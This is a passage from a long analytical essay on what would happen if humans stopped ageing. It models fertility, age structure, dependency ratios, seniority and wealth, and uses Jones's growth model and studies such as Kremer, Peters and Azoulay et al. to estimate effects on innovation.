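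Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions, which is a reason for caution. In 1945 the demographer Frank Notestein described Europe and North America as entering "incipient decline", and the baby boom followed. In the 1960s and 1970s, writers such as Paul Ehrlich predicted catastrophic overpopulation, and fertility fell. Weil points out that both worries rest on the idea that nothing keeps fertility at replacement level. He seems right, so there is no particular reason to treat a projection with 1.9 children per woman as the central one.

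Weil attributes much of the long decline in fertility to falling child mortality, because parents who want a certain number of surviving children can have fewer births. But desired family size also fell. Education made it worthwhile to invest more in each child, city children were less useful as workers, and the state took over supporting the old. Religion weakened, women gained more say and better opportunities, and contraception improved.

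Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, presents newer research with Patrick Norrick on the same question. They find that low- and middle-income countries account for most of the recent fall in fertility, so low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. They attribute the fall to modernity, which has made it easier to have no children and more expensive to have a third. These two changes reinforce each other, because if a fifth of women have no children, the others must average more than 2.6 to bring the overall average to 2.1, so many of them must have at least three.

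It isn't clear how many of these causes would still operate if people stopped ageing. Nearly all children in rich countries already survive, so parents there who want a certain number of surviving children wouldn't have fewer births. Support in old age would no longer be a reason to have children. The cost of a third child would remain, but parents would have centuries to pay it.

### Fertility over several centuries

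Today's total fertility rate covers only the 35 or so years in which a woman can have children. A rate of 1.5 could mean that women want only one or two children however long they live, or that they would keep having a child every 23 years or so if menopause didn't stop them. A woman who kept up that pace for 1,000 years would have 43 children. Present data can't show which is true, because nobody has yet been fertile for long enough.

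Neither extreme is likely. But so few births are needed to replace deaths that even a mild wish for more children would make the population grow. At a life expectancy of 1,000 years, the population stays constant if each woman has about one child every 500 years. Raising a child to 20 takes up a quarter of an 80-year life but 2% of a 1,000-year life, so a couple whose children left home two centuries ago might well want another. If women had a child once a century from the age of 20, the population would grow by about 0.35% a year and double roughly every two centuries.

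There is also reason to expect people to have fewer children than they do now. Many people today have a child in their thirties because they can't wait any longer. Without that deadline they could put it off indefinitely, and some would never have one. In a projection of a few decades, a long postponement looks the same as a decision never to have children, but after five hundred years the two lead to very different populations.

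## Working out the age structure

Birth and death rates determine how old a population's members are as well as how many there are. In a stationary population, the number of people at each age is B times the chance of surviving to it, and dividing that by K = Be removes B:

share of people at age a = (chance of surviving to age a) ÷ e.

Suppose again that everyone in the short-lived population dies at exactly 80. The chance of surviving to any younger age is then 1, so each year of age contains 1/80 of the population, or 1.25%, and people under 20 make up 25%. In the long-lived population, each of those years contains only about 0.1%, and people under 20 make up about 2%. A village of 800 would have 200 people under 20 if its population were short-lived and about 16 if it were long-lived.

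Heuveline (2023), in *Interpreting changes in life expectancy during temporary mortality shocks*, uses the same formula for a real population's "stationary equivalent", the population that would emerge if death rates and the yearly number of births stayed constant and nobody migrated. The two can have quite different age structures. Carey and Rao (2025), in *Stationary Population Dynamics Reveal a Structural Typology of Global Aging*, estimate that people aged 65 and over made up 9.3% of the world's population in 2020 but would make up 18.0% of its stationary equivalent, with a life expectancy of 72 in both.

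The long-lived population has a median age of about 693 and a mean age of 1,000. Its mean age equals its average age at death, whereas people in the short-lived population are 40 on average and die at 80. A symmetry that Carey and Rao use explains this. In a stationary population, as many people are aged 50 as have exactly 50 years left. Every year, as many people turn 50 as die over 50, since otherwise the group over 50 would grow or shrink. The people who will die over 50 in 50 years' time are the people alive today with 50 years left.

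The same goes for any other number of years, so the mean age equals the mean number of years left. In the short-lived population, both are 40. In the long-lived one, everyone can expect to live another 1,000 years, so the mean age is also 1,000. A minority of very old people, including the roughly 5% of the population who are over 3,000, pulls the mean above the median.

### Growth and decline

In a growing or shrinking population, people of different ages also come from generations of different sizes. *Stable Populations*, a set of course notes, gives the general formula for a population that changes at a steady yearly rate r and has a birth rate b:

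share at age a = b × exp(−ra) × (chance of surviving to age a),

where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. If births fall by 0.05% a year, there were about 1.65 times as many a thousand years ago as now, so thousand-year-olds are more common than their survival alone would make them.

With a constant yearly risk of death u, the chance of surviving to age a is exp(−ua), and the growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. So b = u + r, the share at age a is b × exp(−ba), and

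mean age = 1 ÷ (u + r).

Groth (2016), in *Overlapping generations in continuous time*, derives this age distribution for economists' model of perpetual youth. In the model, a few people live far longer than anyone really does. One would expect this in a population that doesn't age, though Groth regards it as an unwelcome feature of the model.

In the shrinking population, u is 0.001 and r is −0.0005, so the mean age tends to 2,000 years:

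| | Short-lived | Long-lived | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share under 20 | 25% | 2% | 1% |
| Share over 80 | 0% | 92% | 96% |
| Median age | 40 | 693 | 1,386 |
| Mean age | 40 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Mean years left | 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Growth makes a population younger. If women had a child once a century, the population would grow by about 0.35% a year, the mean age would settle at around 220, and about 9% of people would be under 20.

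When the risk of death is the same at every age, a population's age structure depends only on its birth rate. A population with one birth per 1,000 people a year has a mean age of 1,000, even if two people per 1,000 die each year and it is shrinking. Demographers have long said, similarly, that falling fertility ages real populations more than falling mortality does. Murphy (2020), in *Use of Counterfactual Population Projections for Assessing the Demographic Determinants*, tested this claim on 11 European countries and found that the answer depends heavily on the comparison's starting year. Early falls in mortality mostly saved children, which made populations younger. Recent falls have mostly kept old people alive, and ending ageing would be an extreme case of this.

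### How long the founding generations stay in the majority

A population settles into these ages if its rates stay constant. *Stable Populations* (2017) explains that the starting ages stop mattering because each year's births, once corrected for growth, are a weighted average of births in earlier years, and repeated averaging evens out the differences. With a risk of death as low as 0.1%, though, the original population takes thousands of years to die out.

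Suppose the short-lived population stops ageing today and births immediately fall to the number that replaces deaths. Children become scarce quickly, since people under 20 fall from 25% of the population to 2% in only 20 years. The rest of the change is very slow:

| Years after the change | Share alive at the start | Mean age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 |
| 100 | 90% | 131 |
| 693 | 50% | 520 |
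| 1,000 | 37% | 647 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 952 |

People born within 80 years of one another remain the majority for almost seven centuries. In the short-lived population, the people alive on any given day become a minority after 40 years and are all dead after 80.

The founders' share after t years is exp(−bt), so it too depends only on the birth rate. If births were half of deaths from the start, the founders would be a majority for nearly 1,400 years, although their numbers would fall as fast as in the stationary case. Their share would fall faster with more births. In the earlier projection with 1.5 children per woman, they make up about 59% of the population after a century.

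### What counts as old

If old age starts at 65, about 94% of the long-lived population is old, although none of them is frail. In *Faster Increases in Human Life Expectancy Could Lead to Slower Population Aging*, Sanderson and Scherbov (2015) instead count people as old once their remaining life expectancy falls below 15 years. They follow the demographer Norman Ryder, who argued that remaining life expectancy is a better guide to health and dependence than age. By this measure, French women became old at 58.4 in 1900 and at 74.6 in 2012.

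Sanderson and Scherbov adjust the median age in a similar way. The "prospective" median age for 2050 is the age at which people in 2013 had as many years left as people of median age will have in 2050. They projected Germany's population with three different rates of gain in life expectancy, keeping fertility and migration the same. German women had a median age of 46.5 in 2013, and the projections for 2050 are:

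| Gains in life expectancy | Ordinary median age | Prospective median age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Half as fast as expected | 50.9 | 47.4 |
| As fast as expected | 52.6 | 45.6 |

Faster gains in life expectancy make the median woman older in years lived, but they add even more to the years she has left. In the last row, she is effectively younger than the median woman in 2013. The pattern is the same in all 39 European countries that Sanderson and Scherbov examined. These gains don't cancel the effect of low fertility, because when a population ages only because it has fewer births, both medians rise equally.

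By this definition, nobody is old in either the long-lived or the shrinking population, because without ageing nobody's expected years left ever drop below 15. But Carey and Rao's main measure, mean years left divided by mean years lived, would place the shrinking population far towards the "old" end of their scale. Its value would be 0.5, compared with 1 in any stationary population and 1.35 for the world in 2020.

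The 15-year threshold is a better guide than Carey and Rao's ratio to how much care people need, but the ratio is a better guide to how few newcomers there are. The threshold works today because illness and health spending are concentrated in the last years of life. People who die in accidents at 900 would not have those final years of illness and high spending, so counting the old would no longer help in planning hospitals or pensions.

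### Workers and dependants

The dependency ratio is the number of people too young or too old to work for every 100 people of working age. If people in the short-lived population work from 20 to 65, there are 44 children and 33 pensioners for every 100 workers. In the long-lived population there would be two children and no pensioners if everyone kept working.

If everyone still retired at 65 on a pension for life, the long-lived population would eventually have 22 pensioners for each worker. Just 50 years after death rates changed, 77% of people would already be over 65, and there would be nearly four pensioners for each worker. To keep three workers for each pensioner, as in the short-lived population, people would have to retire at about age 1,400, which only a quarter of them would reach.

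Private pensions would have the same problem. A life annuity pays its holder an income until death, and the insurer keeps the money of those who die early to pay those who live longer. In Groth's model, competition makes the yearly return equal the interest rate plus the risk of death. At 2% interest, savings of $100,000 would bring in $7,000 a year if the risk of death were 5%, but only $2,100 if it were 0.1%. People could still live off their savings for centuries, but they would need to save much more.

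Similarly, Hughes and colleagues found in a simulation that a larger and healthier workforce would speed up economic growth, but that paying for such long lives would mean virtually ending retirement and restructuring government finances, unless new technology transformed production. Bogojević, Balaž and Karapandža (2008) conclude in *Consequences of increased longevity on wealth, fertility, and population growth* that repeated life extension drives the dependency ratio to zero. This follows almost directly from their assumption that people whose lives are extended stay healthy and work.

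Two dependants per 100 workers may also be too low. People who live for a thousand years have many chances to suffer disabling injuries, so the figure holds only if medicine can repair those too.

### Seniority and wealth

Some evidence suggests that retirement also makes room for younger people. Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues (2023), in *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets*, found that when older Italian workers retired later, their younger colleagues got fewer promotions and smaller pay rises, though only in firms with few openings for promotion. *Wage and Promotion Impacts of Older Workers Delaying Retirement* (2021), a summary from the American National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that each year of delay lowered younger coworkers' wage growth by 2.5% a year. Badalyan (2026), in *Crowded Career Ladders*, found that after a German reform raised women's early retirement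 age by at least three years, firms promoted and hired fewer younger workers, and middle-aged people just below the older women lost most.

The problem seems to be worst where firms grow slowly. *Countries for Old Men* (Bianchi and Paradisi, 2024) found that younger workers have become less likely to hold high-ranking jobs, and that the pay gap between young and old has widened most in large, old, slow-growing firms. The evidence includes records of 38 million workers in Italy and Germany, according to NBER's *Pay Trajectories for Younger and Older Workers in Europe*. *The Age Divide in the American Workplace* (Bianchi and Paradisi, 2026) reports that the gap in management jobs between workers over 50 and those under 30 has also widened substantially in the United States.

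In *Individual mobility, population growth and labor force participation*, Cantrell and Clark (1982) extended an older model of promotion in a stationary population and found that slower population growth reduces people's promotion prospects, while earlier retirement improves them. A long-lived population that wasn't growing probably wouldn't have much retirement either.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the oldest tenth of workers hold all the senior posts. In the short-lived population, these are the workers over about 60, so every worker gets a turn. In the long-lived population, if nobody retires, they are the workers over about 2,300, and only one in ten of those who start work at 20 lives that long. In the shrinking population, the age is about 4,600, and one in a hundred reaches it. With one child per woman per century, the age would be around 530, and 60% would reach it.

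No real economy has promotions based purely on age, and employers would have strong reasons to avoid such a system if workers lived for centuries. The retirement studies cover delays of a few years in firms that hadn't planned for them, so they are much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size over centuries.

The evidence on wealth is weaker still. Bogojević and colleagues describe a toy model in which everyone extends their life whenever they can afford to. In one version, wealth grows by half in each period and an extension costs 3 units. Anyone who starts with 6 units ends with 9, pays 3 and is back at 6, so they can keep paying for ever. Someone who starts with 4 has only 3 left after one extension and eventually can't pay. The population splits into "mortals" and "immortals" who never mix, though in other versions some descendants of mortals become immortals.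 The split depends on the treatment being expensive, and would not arise from this cause in the running example, where everyone has the same death rate.

Even with equal access, small advantages of age would add up. If a person's wealth grew by 0.05% for each year of age, the older half would own 50.5% of all wealth in the short-lived population and 71% in the long-lived one. Inheritance would do little to redistribute this wealth, because only about 0.1% of it would pass to heirs each year. This calculation leaves out taxes and heavy spending by the old, either of which could easily reverse the result.

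### Children and voters

Godwin's "people of men, and not of children" fairly describes the long-lived population. It has about 50 adults for every person under 20, compared with three in the short-lived one. If two parents raised every child, at most 4% of adults would be raising a child at any time. People would still have two children each on average, but most would spend nearly all their lives without a child at home, and many villages would have too few children to fill a school. Whether adults would become less playful or less concerned about the future is conjecture.

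The effect on elections is easier to calculate. With a voting age of 18, people under 30 would be about 19% of eligible voters in the short-lived population and 1.2% in the long-lived one, where the founding generations would remain a majority of the electorate for about 710 years. That would matter most if people rarely changed their minds. Suppose 30% of the founders and 70% of everyone born later support some reform, and nobody switches sides. The reform would then gain majority support in the whole population after 40 years in the short-lived case and 693 years in the long-lived one.

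People today seem to change their opinions fairly rarely. Vaisey (2023), in *How common is opinion change*, used surveys that questioned the same people up to 17 times, and concluded that most cultural change now comes from new generations replacing old ones. Vaisey does give gay rights as an example of an issue prominent enough to change people's minds.

Sociologists had argued for the importance of new generations long before there were such surveys. Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, calls generational replacement "demographic metabolism" and sees each year's births as both a threat to stability and a chance for society to change. In the 1920s Karl Mannheim imagined a society where one generation lived for ever and no other followed, in *How the Problem Stands at the Moment*, part of an essay on generations. He argued that it would probably keep its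 basic attitudes once they were established, because nobody would come to its culture afresh, and that only a perfect "elasticity of mind" could make up for the lack of new generations.

Mannheim's thought experiment was more extreme than the long-lived population, which still gets 10 million newcomers a year. He also noted that emigrants and people who change their social class encounter a culture anew, though less completely than a child does. Over a thousand years, a person could emigrate and change class many times. We can't tell from surveys of people who live to 80 how often someone would change their mind over such a long life.

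## Estimating how population size affects innovation

Mannheim worried about a society with too few newcomers, but economists who study long-run growth worry more about one with too few people, because in most of their models people are the source of new ideas.

Unlike other goods, ideas aren't used up when people use them, so economists call them non-rival. Kuruc and Manley give the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of salt, sugar and water that prevents deaths from dehydration. The salt runs out, but every carer in the world can use the recipe at the same time. When more people share a field, each gets less food from it, but a recipe is just as useful to each person however many people use it. If twice as many people find twice as many ideas, everyone can use all of them, and income per person rises.

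### Jones's model

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, turns this reasoning into a model that can be solved on paper. Let N be the number of people and A the stock of knowledge, measured so that doubling A doubles income per person. Then

yearly growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β).

The constant α sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra people help. If λ is 1, twice as many people find ideas twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If β is 3, the same number of people make knowledge grow an eighth as fast once it has doubled. The model has no separate class of researchers, since everyone may have a useful idea while working.

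Multiplying both sides by A^β shows that A^β rises by β × α × N^λ each year, however large A already is. The future of knowledge therefore depends on what happens to N. With A0 for today's knowledge and g0 for its growth rate today, there are three cases:

- If the population grows at a steady rate n, the yearly additions to A^β grow at the rate λn. Knowledge ends up growing exponentially, at λn/β a year.
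- If the population is constant, the additions are equal every year, so A/A0 = (1 + βg0t)^(1/β) after t years. Growth slows but never stops.
- If the population shrinks at a rate h, the additions shrink too and have a finite sum. Knowledge approaches a ceiling of (1 + βg0/(λh))^(1/β) times today's level.

Suppose g0 is 1%, β is 3 and λ is 1, and set today's knowledge at 1. In a constant population, the cube of knowledge rises by 0.03 a year and reaches 31 after a thousand years, so knowledge is then about 3.1 times today's level. In the running example, the population shrinks by 0.05% a year. The yearly additions to the cube shrink at the same rate, so they total at most 60 however long the process runs. The cube therefore never exceeds 61, which limits knowledge to about 3.9 times today's level.

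The table also includes two other populations for comparison. One grows by 0.35% a year, as in the earlier case where women have a child once a century. The other shrinks by 0.83% a year, and its women have about 1.6 children each, at an average age of 30.

| Population | Knowledge after 100 years (today = 1) | After 1,000 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing by 0.35% a year | 1.7 | 6.5 | None |
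| Constant | 1.6 | 3.1 | None |
| Shrinking by 0.05% a year | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Shrinking by 0.83% a year | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The short-lived and long-lived populations share the second row because they are the same size. The model doesn't include births or ages, so a 900-year-old counts as much as a 30-year-old. Whether they contribute equally to innovation is a separate question from the effect of population size.

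The shrinking population hardly falls behind in the first thousand years, and the constant population needs 2,000 years to reach the level at which the shrinking one would stop. In general, this takes 1/(λh) years, which is only about 120 years if the population declines by 0.83% a year. Any steady decline leads to a ceiling, but the speed of the decline matters a great deal.

After a thousand years, the growing population in the table has about 330 billion people, 33 times as many as the constant one, but only about twice as much knowledge.

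In the outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet", living standards reach a ceiling while the population dwindles. He finds that if the population declined by 1% a year, income per person would level off at 60% to 90% above today's. In an older kind of model, where ideas don't get harder to find, the same decline would let income reach 2.7 times its present level. In a discussion of Jones's paper, also titled *The End of Economic Growth?*, Kortum (2022) imagined the last million people on Earth and was "not sure I care if they're only 2.7 times richer than us". His point about income is fair, because even with the ceiling the last people would be richer on average than people are today. The case against such a future therefore has to rest mostly on how few of them there would be.

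Jones also asks whether a society could change course by choosing births to maximise the welfare of a typical family line, including the benefit of children's future ideas to everyone else. If it starts early enough, population and income grow for ever. If it waits until knowledge is growing by less than about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to an empty planet, because an extra person then adds too little to a very large stock of knowledge. With the figures used here, growth falls to 0.1% after about 300 years in the constant population and 275 in the shrinking one. But the threshold depends on death rates and how much people want children, so it may be quite different for people who live 1,000 years.

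### How well the parameters are known

Jones takes β from case studies by Bloom and colleagues, who found values of about 3 if λ is 1 and about 2 if λ is 3/4. The second pair gives more optimistic results. A constant population would have 4.6 times today's knowledge after a thousand years, and the two ceilings in the table would rise from 3.9 to 7.4 and from 1.7 to 2.1.

The long-run effect of population size depends most on the ratio λ/β. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) puts this ratio between 0.2 and 0.5, based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues, and notes that other methods give higher values.

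The older models in effect set β to zero. With a constant population, knowledge would then keep growing by 1% a year and reach 22,000 times today's level after a thousand years. Jones objected to this assumption in the 1990s because it implies that growth speeds up as population rises, but productivity growth didn't speed up in the decades after the Second World War.

How quickly societies lose knowledge is also uncertain, and hardly anyone has studied it. If 0.1% of knowledge disappeared every year, a constant population that started with 1% growth would stop advancing at about 2.2 times today's level. A shrinking population would eventually lose knowledge faster than it gained it, as Jones acknowledges.

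All these figures extrapolate from decades of data to a thousand years, so the order of the rows in the table is more reliable than the numbers in them.

### Evidence from history

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) uses the longest record. Kremer assumed, like Malthus, that technology limited population for most of history, so that population growth indicates technological progress. If more people also produce more technology, population should grow faster as it gets larger. By Kremer's figures, it did so for a very long time, growing by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, by 0.073% between then and 1600, and by about 2% in the 1960s. The pattern ended only when rising incomes began to lower birth rates.

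This could be a coincidence, since many things besides population changed over those millennia. Kremer therefore also compared regions that lost contact with one another when the ice age ended and rising seas flooded the land bridges between them:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
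| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |

Larger regions presumably had more people at the start, and by 1500 they also had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, the mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On the much smaller Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with population, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions would rank in the same order by technology as by land area.

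Kremer's comparison of isolated regions is suggestive, but it covers only four regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals. His simple model also predicts far too few people in the Americas. The comparison doesn't work for countries today because ideas now cross borders. As Kremer says, Belgium is rich without having invented much of the technology it uses.

### Refugees in West Germany

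The effect of population size on innovation is hard to estimate from modern data because people move to places that are already doing well. *Market Size and Spatial Growth* (Peters 2022) studies a case in which migrants couldn't choose where to settle. After the Second World War, about 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from Eastern Europe arrived in West Germany, raising its population by about 20%. The American and British military governments sent them mainly to places where housing had survived the bombing, and restricted movement until the late 1940s.

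Peters compared more than 500 counties. Where the refugees' share of the population was 10 percentage points higher in 1950, the total population had grown by about 13% more since 1939. Income per person was no higher in 1950, but by 1961 it was about 5–6% higher, and more people worked in manufacturing. One would expect this delay if a larger population gradually attracts new firms and products.

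Kuruc and Manley go too far in calling the settlement "near-random". Peters says the refugees were not randomly assigned, since they went disproportionately to poorer, rural counties. He controlled for population density, bomb damage and other pre-war differences, and got similar results when he compared counties based on their distance from the places the refugees came from.

County results can't show the effect on the whole country, because one county may gain a factory that another loses. Peters estimated the national effect using a model fitted to the county data. The model implies that the refugees lowered national income per person by about 3% at first but had raised it by about 12% after 25 years. This gain is larger than Jones's parameters imply, although some of it comes from farm workers moving into industry, which a rich country can't repeat.

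About two thirds of the refugees were of working age, so they are a better guide to a population that grows because adults stop dying than to one that grows because more babies are born.

### Ideas against resources

A larger population also has to share land, minerals and fish among more people. Eden and Kuruc compare this loss with the gain from ideas. In their model, a 1% larger population changes long-run income per person by roughly

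λ/β − (share of income that goes to owners of natural resources) per cent.

The share of income that goes to owners of natural resources measures how tightly those resources limit production. If farmland were very scarce, people would bid up its price and landowners would receive a large part of all income. Owners of farmland, timber, minerals and fossil fuels together receive about 3% of world income. That share has shown no trend over the past half century, during which the population doubled.

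On these numbers, if the world's population settled at 5 billion instead of 10 billion, the extra resources per person would raise income by about 2%, while the smaller stock of ideas would lower it by 13% to 29%.

The result applies only to populations near today's size. Eden and Kuruc also assume that people use resources sustainably, and they leave out climate change on the grounds that population changes too slowly to affect total emissions much. Their 3% figure is little reason for confidence about a population of 31 billion, let alone 125 billion. In the running example, the short-lived and long-lived populations don't differ in their pressure on resources, because both stay at 10 billion.

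Weil disputes the argument that we need more people to invent solutions to a resource crisis, because a larger population would also use up the resources sooner. He says that for any given amount of resources already used, technology is more advanced if the population has grown slowly.

### The gain from 20 more healthy years

Kuruc and Manley use these estimates to predict what would happen if treatments delayed ageing by 20 years. They expect income per person to rise by at least 50%, and the calculation has two main parts:

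1. Life expectancy rises from 80 to 100, so the population grows by 25%. Working life rises from 40 to 60 years, so the number of workers and total output grow by 50%. Kuruc and Manley subtract one from the other and get a gain of 25% per person.
2. Each 1% increase in the working-age population raises income per person by 0.5%, a figure at the cautious end of Peters's estimates. With 50% more workers, that is another 25%.

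The first gain should be 20%, because output per person is 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2 times as high. The correction doesn't change the total, since 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

Kuruc and Manley hold births fixed, so their long-lived population grows. Suppose births instead fell by a fifth, keeping the population the same size. People would still work for 60 years out of 100 instead of 40 out of 80, so the first gain would still be 20%. But there would be only 20% more workers, so the second gain would fall from 25% to 10%. Income per person would rise by about 32%, and the rest of the increase in the original estimate depends on having more people.

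The long-lived population would gain more from work, because 98% of its members are of working age, compared with 56% of the short-lived population. At the same output per worker, income per person would be 74% higher. If only workers have ideas, Jones's model also predicts a modest gain in knowledge, which would reach about 3.8 times today's level after a thousand years instead of 3.1 times. Both are one-time gains that depend on people continuing to work for centuries.

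### Faster progress or better lives

Economists usually compare how rich people are in a given year. *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2024) argues that this is misleading if what matters is how well people's lives go. If λ is 1, knowledge depends only on the total number of years people have lived so far. A larger population makes discoveries sooner, but it also accumulates those years of life sooner.

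Kuruc gives an example with 20 billion people who each live 100 years, and an invention that takes a trillion person-years of work. If 10 billion people live in one century and 10 billion in the next, the invention arrives when the second group replaces the first, so only the second group has it, for their whole lives. If all 20 billion live at once, it arrives after 50 years and everyone has it for half their life. Either way, people live a trillion person-years without the invention and a trillion with it.

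This also explains why the shrinking population's knowledge has a ceiling. If the population starts at 10 billion and shrinks by 0.05% a year, its members will live a total of 20 trillion person-years before it dies out. A constant population of 10 billion lives that many person-years, and reaches the same level of knowledge, in 2,000 years.

If λ is below 1, the usual conclusion reverses. At λ = 3/4, doubling the population speeds up discovery by only 68%, so people have less knowledge available in the average year of life. Loss of knowledge has the opposite effect, because people benefit from living soon after a discovery, before it is forgotten. Kuruc thinks plausible rates of loss are too low to settle the matter, and knows of no strong evidence on whether λ is above or below 1 at today's population size.

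This argument doesn't contradict Eden and Kuruc's result. They compare the incomes that populations of different sizes reach in the long run, whereas Kuruc compares people who have had the same number of person-years before them. His comparison is more useful for population ethics, which is about people's lives rather than when they are lived. It weakens the claim that extra people make other people's lives better, but not the claim that the extra people's own lives are good. For the second claim, Kuruc says, what matters is how many people will ever live.

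If the short-lived and long-lived populations have the same number of workers, they have the same knowledge in every year. But the short-lived population divides those years among many people, most of whom see little progress. Someone who lived for the next 80 years would see knowledge rise by about half, while someone who lived for the next 1,000 years would see it triple.

### More ideas from fewer people

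Jones's model ties the number of people who have ideas to the size of the population. Weil objects that this poorly describes the coming decades, because the number of researchers will keep growing as China, India and other countries educate more people and join the technological frontier. He cites a projection in which world population starts to fall in 2075 but the number of people with secondary education is still rising in 2100. He adds that having more babies is an inefficient way to get more scientists when governments could educate more of the people who already exist.

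The world probably has a lot of undiscovered talent. In a paper quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones asks how many new Einsteins the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors.

A tenfold increase in the share of people doing research would offset a tenfold fall in population. That fall would take about 4,600 years if the population shrank by 0.05% a year, but only about 280 years at 0.83%. The shrinking population in the running example would therefore not reach the ceiling on the share of people doing research for a very long time.

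But the share can't rise forever, and past growth has already relied on such increases. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021). For Our Posterity quotes a rough calculation that temporary changes account for 1.7 of those 2 percentage points since the 1950s.

Jones makes a similar point about better education. If each generation starts from scratch and spends 16 years in school, it reaches a high level of skill, but there is no evidence that the same 16 years can keep making each generation more skilled than the last. People who live 1,000 years could study for much longer, and they wouldn't have to start again every few decades. That would raise the level of skill, but it would produce endless growth only if learning never ran into diminishing returns.

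Jones notes that automated research could mean the number of people no longer limits the number of ideas. If machines can do most research, the ceilings above will no longer apply. AI systems have already helped to solve some open problems in mathematics, but progress may be slower in fields that need laboratories or clinical trials.

Jones also mentions that longer lives could offer an escape, because the population could grow despite low fertility if mortality fell to zero. The earlier calculations showed that this growth couldn't last for ever with fewer than two children per woman. The population would level off, and knowledge would then follow the constant-population case, growing more and more slowly but without an upper limit.

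## Estimating how slower turnover affects innovation

Jones's model assumes that 900-year-olds have as many new ideas as thirty-year-olds, which many people would doubt. They worry that new ideas depend on new people, because those who built their careers on the old ideas won't give them up. The saying that science advances one funeral at a time paraphrases the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up", not because it convinces them.

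Senior posts would fall vacant less often in the long-lived population. Suppose a field has 1,000 of them. If people hold them for 35 years, about 29 fall vacant each year, a turnover of 3%. If people hold them for 900 years, about one falls vacant each year, a turnover of 0.1%, and after a century nine tenths of the posts would still have the same holders. In the shrinking population, the field would abolish half of the vacated posts, so it would appoint about one newcomer every two years.

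### Four ways to hold up progress

There are four common explanations of how long-serving scientists might slow their fields down:

- The brain declines with age, so older people find it harder to take in new ideas.
- People grow attached to their own earlier work and to what they learned when they were young.
- Established people control journals, grants and appointments, and can keep newcomers out.
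- The number of senior posts is fixed, so nobody can move up until someone leaves.

Ending ageing would by definition prevent the brain from declining with age. Kuruc and Manley think this decline explains at least some of senior researchers' inflexibility, though they cite only one study. But researchers could become more attached to their earlier work, because they would have more of it to defend. James Evans, a sociologist who studies ageing scientists, compares them to ageing musicians whose fans only want to hear the old hits (Steimer 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). That pressure comes from having a reputation, which people would keep for centuries.

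Control of funds and the shortage of posts depend on institutions. Both problems would get much worse if nobody retired and the rules stayed the same.

### Fields that lost their leader

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is the best test of Planck's remark. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. It compares the 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists stayed alive.

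| Papers in the subfield | Change after the leader's death |
|---|---|
| By the leader's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most cited 1% of papers | +38% |
| By all authors | +5.2%, with a margin of error that includes zero |

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so their output could fall by a fifth without lowering the total. The additional papers by other scientists dealt with the subfield's mainstream questions but drew on more recent work and literature from outside the subfield.

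This supports Planck's view that a leader's death makes room for new ideas, but gives much less support to his view that those ideas must come from a new generation. Most of the newcomers were scientists from other fields, and very few were publishing for the first time. Azoulay and colleagues add that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices do. A long-lived population would still have plenty of experienced outsiders, but it would lack the vacancies that leaders' deaths create.

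The leaders rarely controlled funding or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they didn't want to compete with someone so eminent. Outsiders' output rose by 13% after the death of a leader with an above-average citation record, compared with 4% after the deaths of other leaders. Former collaborators may have kept some outsiders away too. After the deaths of the most eminent leaders, outsiders published 14% more papers in subfields where few of the leader's collaborators had served on funding panels, but no more than before where many had. These comparisons between subfields are only correlations.

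Most of the effect came from leaders who died relatively young, and the deaths of older leaders changed little. If the main obstacle were stubbornness caused by aging brains, one would expect the deaths of older leaders to matter more, although these leaders may already have lost much of their influence.

It isn't clear that science as a whole gained from these deaths. The outsiders published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The leaders had also made large contributions earlier in their careers, and some gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared methods. Azoulay and colleagues therefore call the effect on welfare ambiguous.

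Their result is also hard to extend to leaders who stay for centuries. Today an outsider can wait ten years for a leader to retire. If waiting were hopeless, outsiders might challenge leaders sooner or avoid those fields for good.

### How scientists change over a career

Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) studied whole careers in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, using a database of about 241 million articles. Their main results come from 1.1 million scientists who published at least ten papers over 20 years or more. The work these scientists cited was eight years old on average at the start of their careers and twelve years old after four decades, an increase of roughly one month per year.

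They also returned to familiar topics and became more critical of other people's work, especially that of younger scientists. Over 30 years, the share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15%. But Cui and colleagues counted as critical any citation that compares or contrasts two pieces of work, and many such comparisons are friendly.

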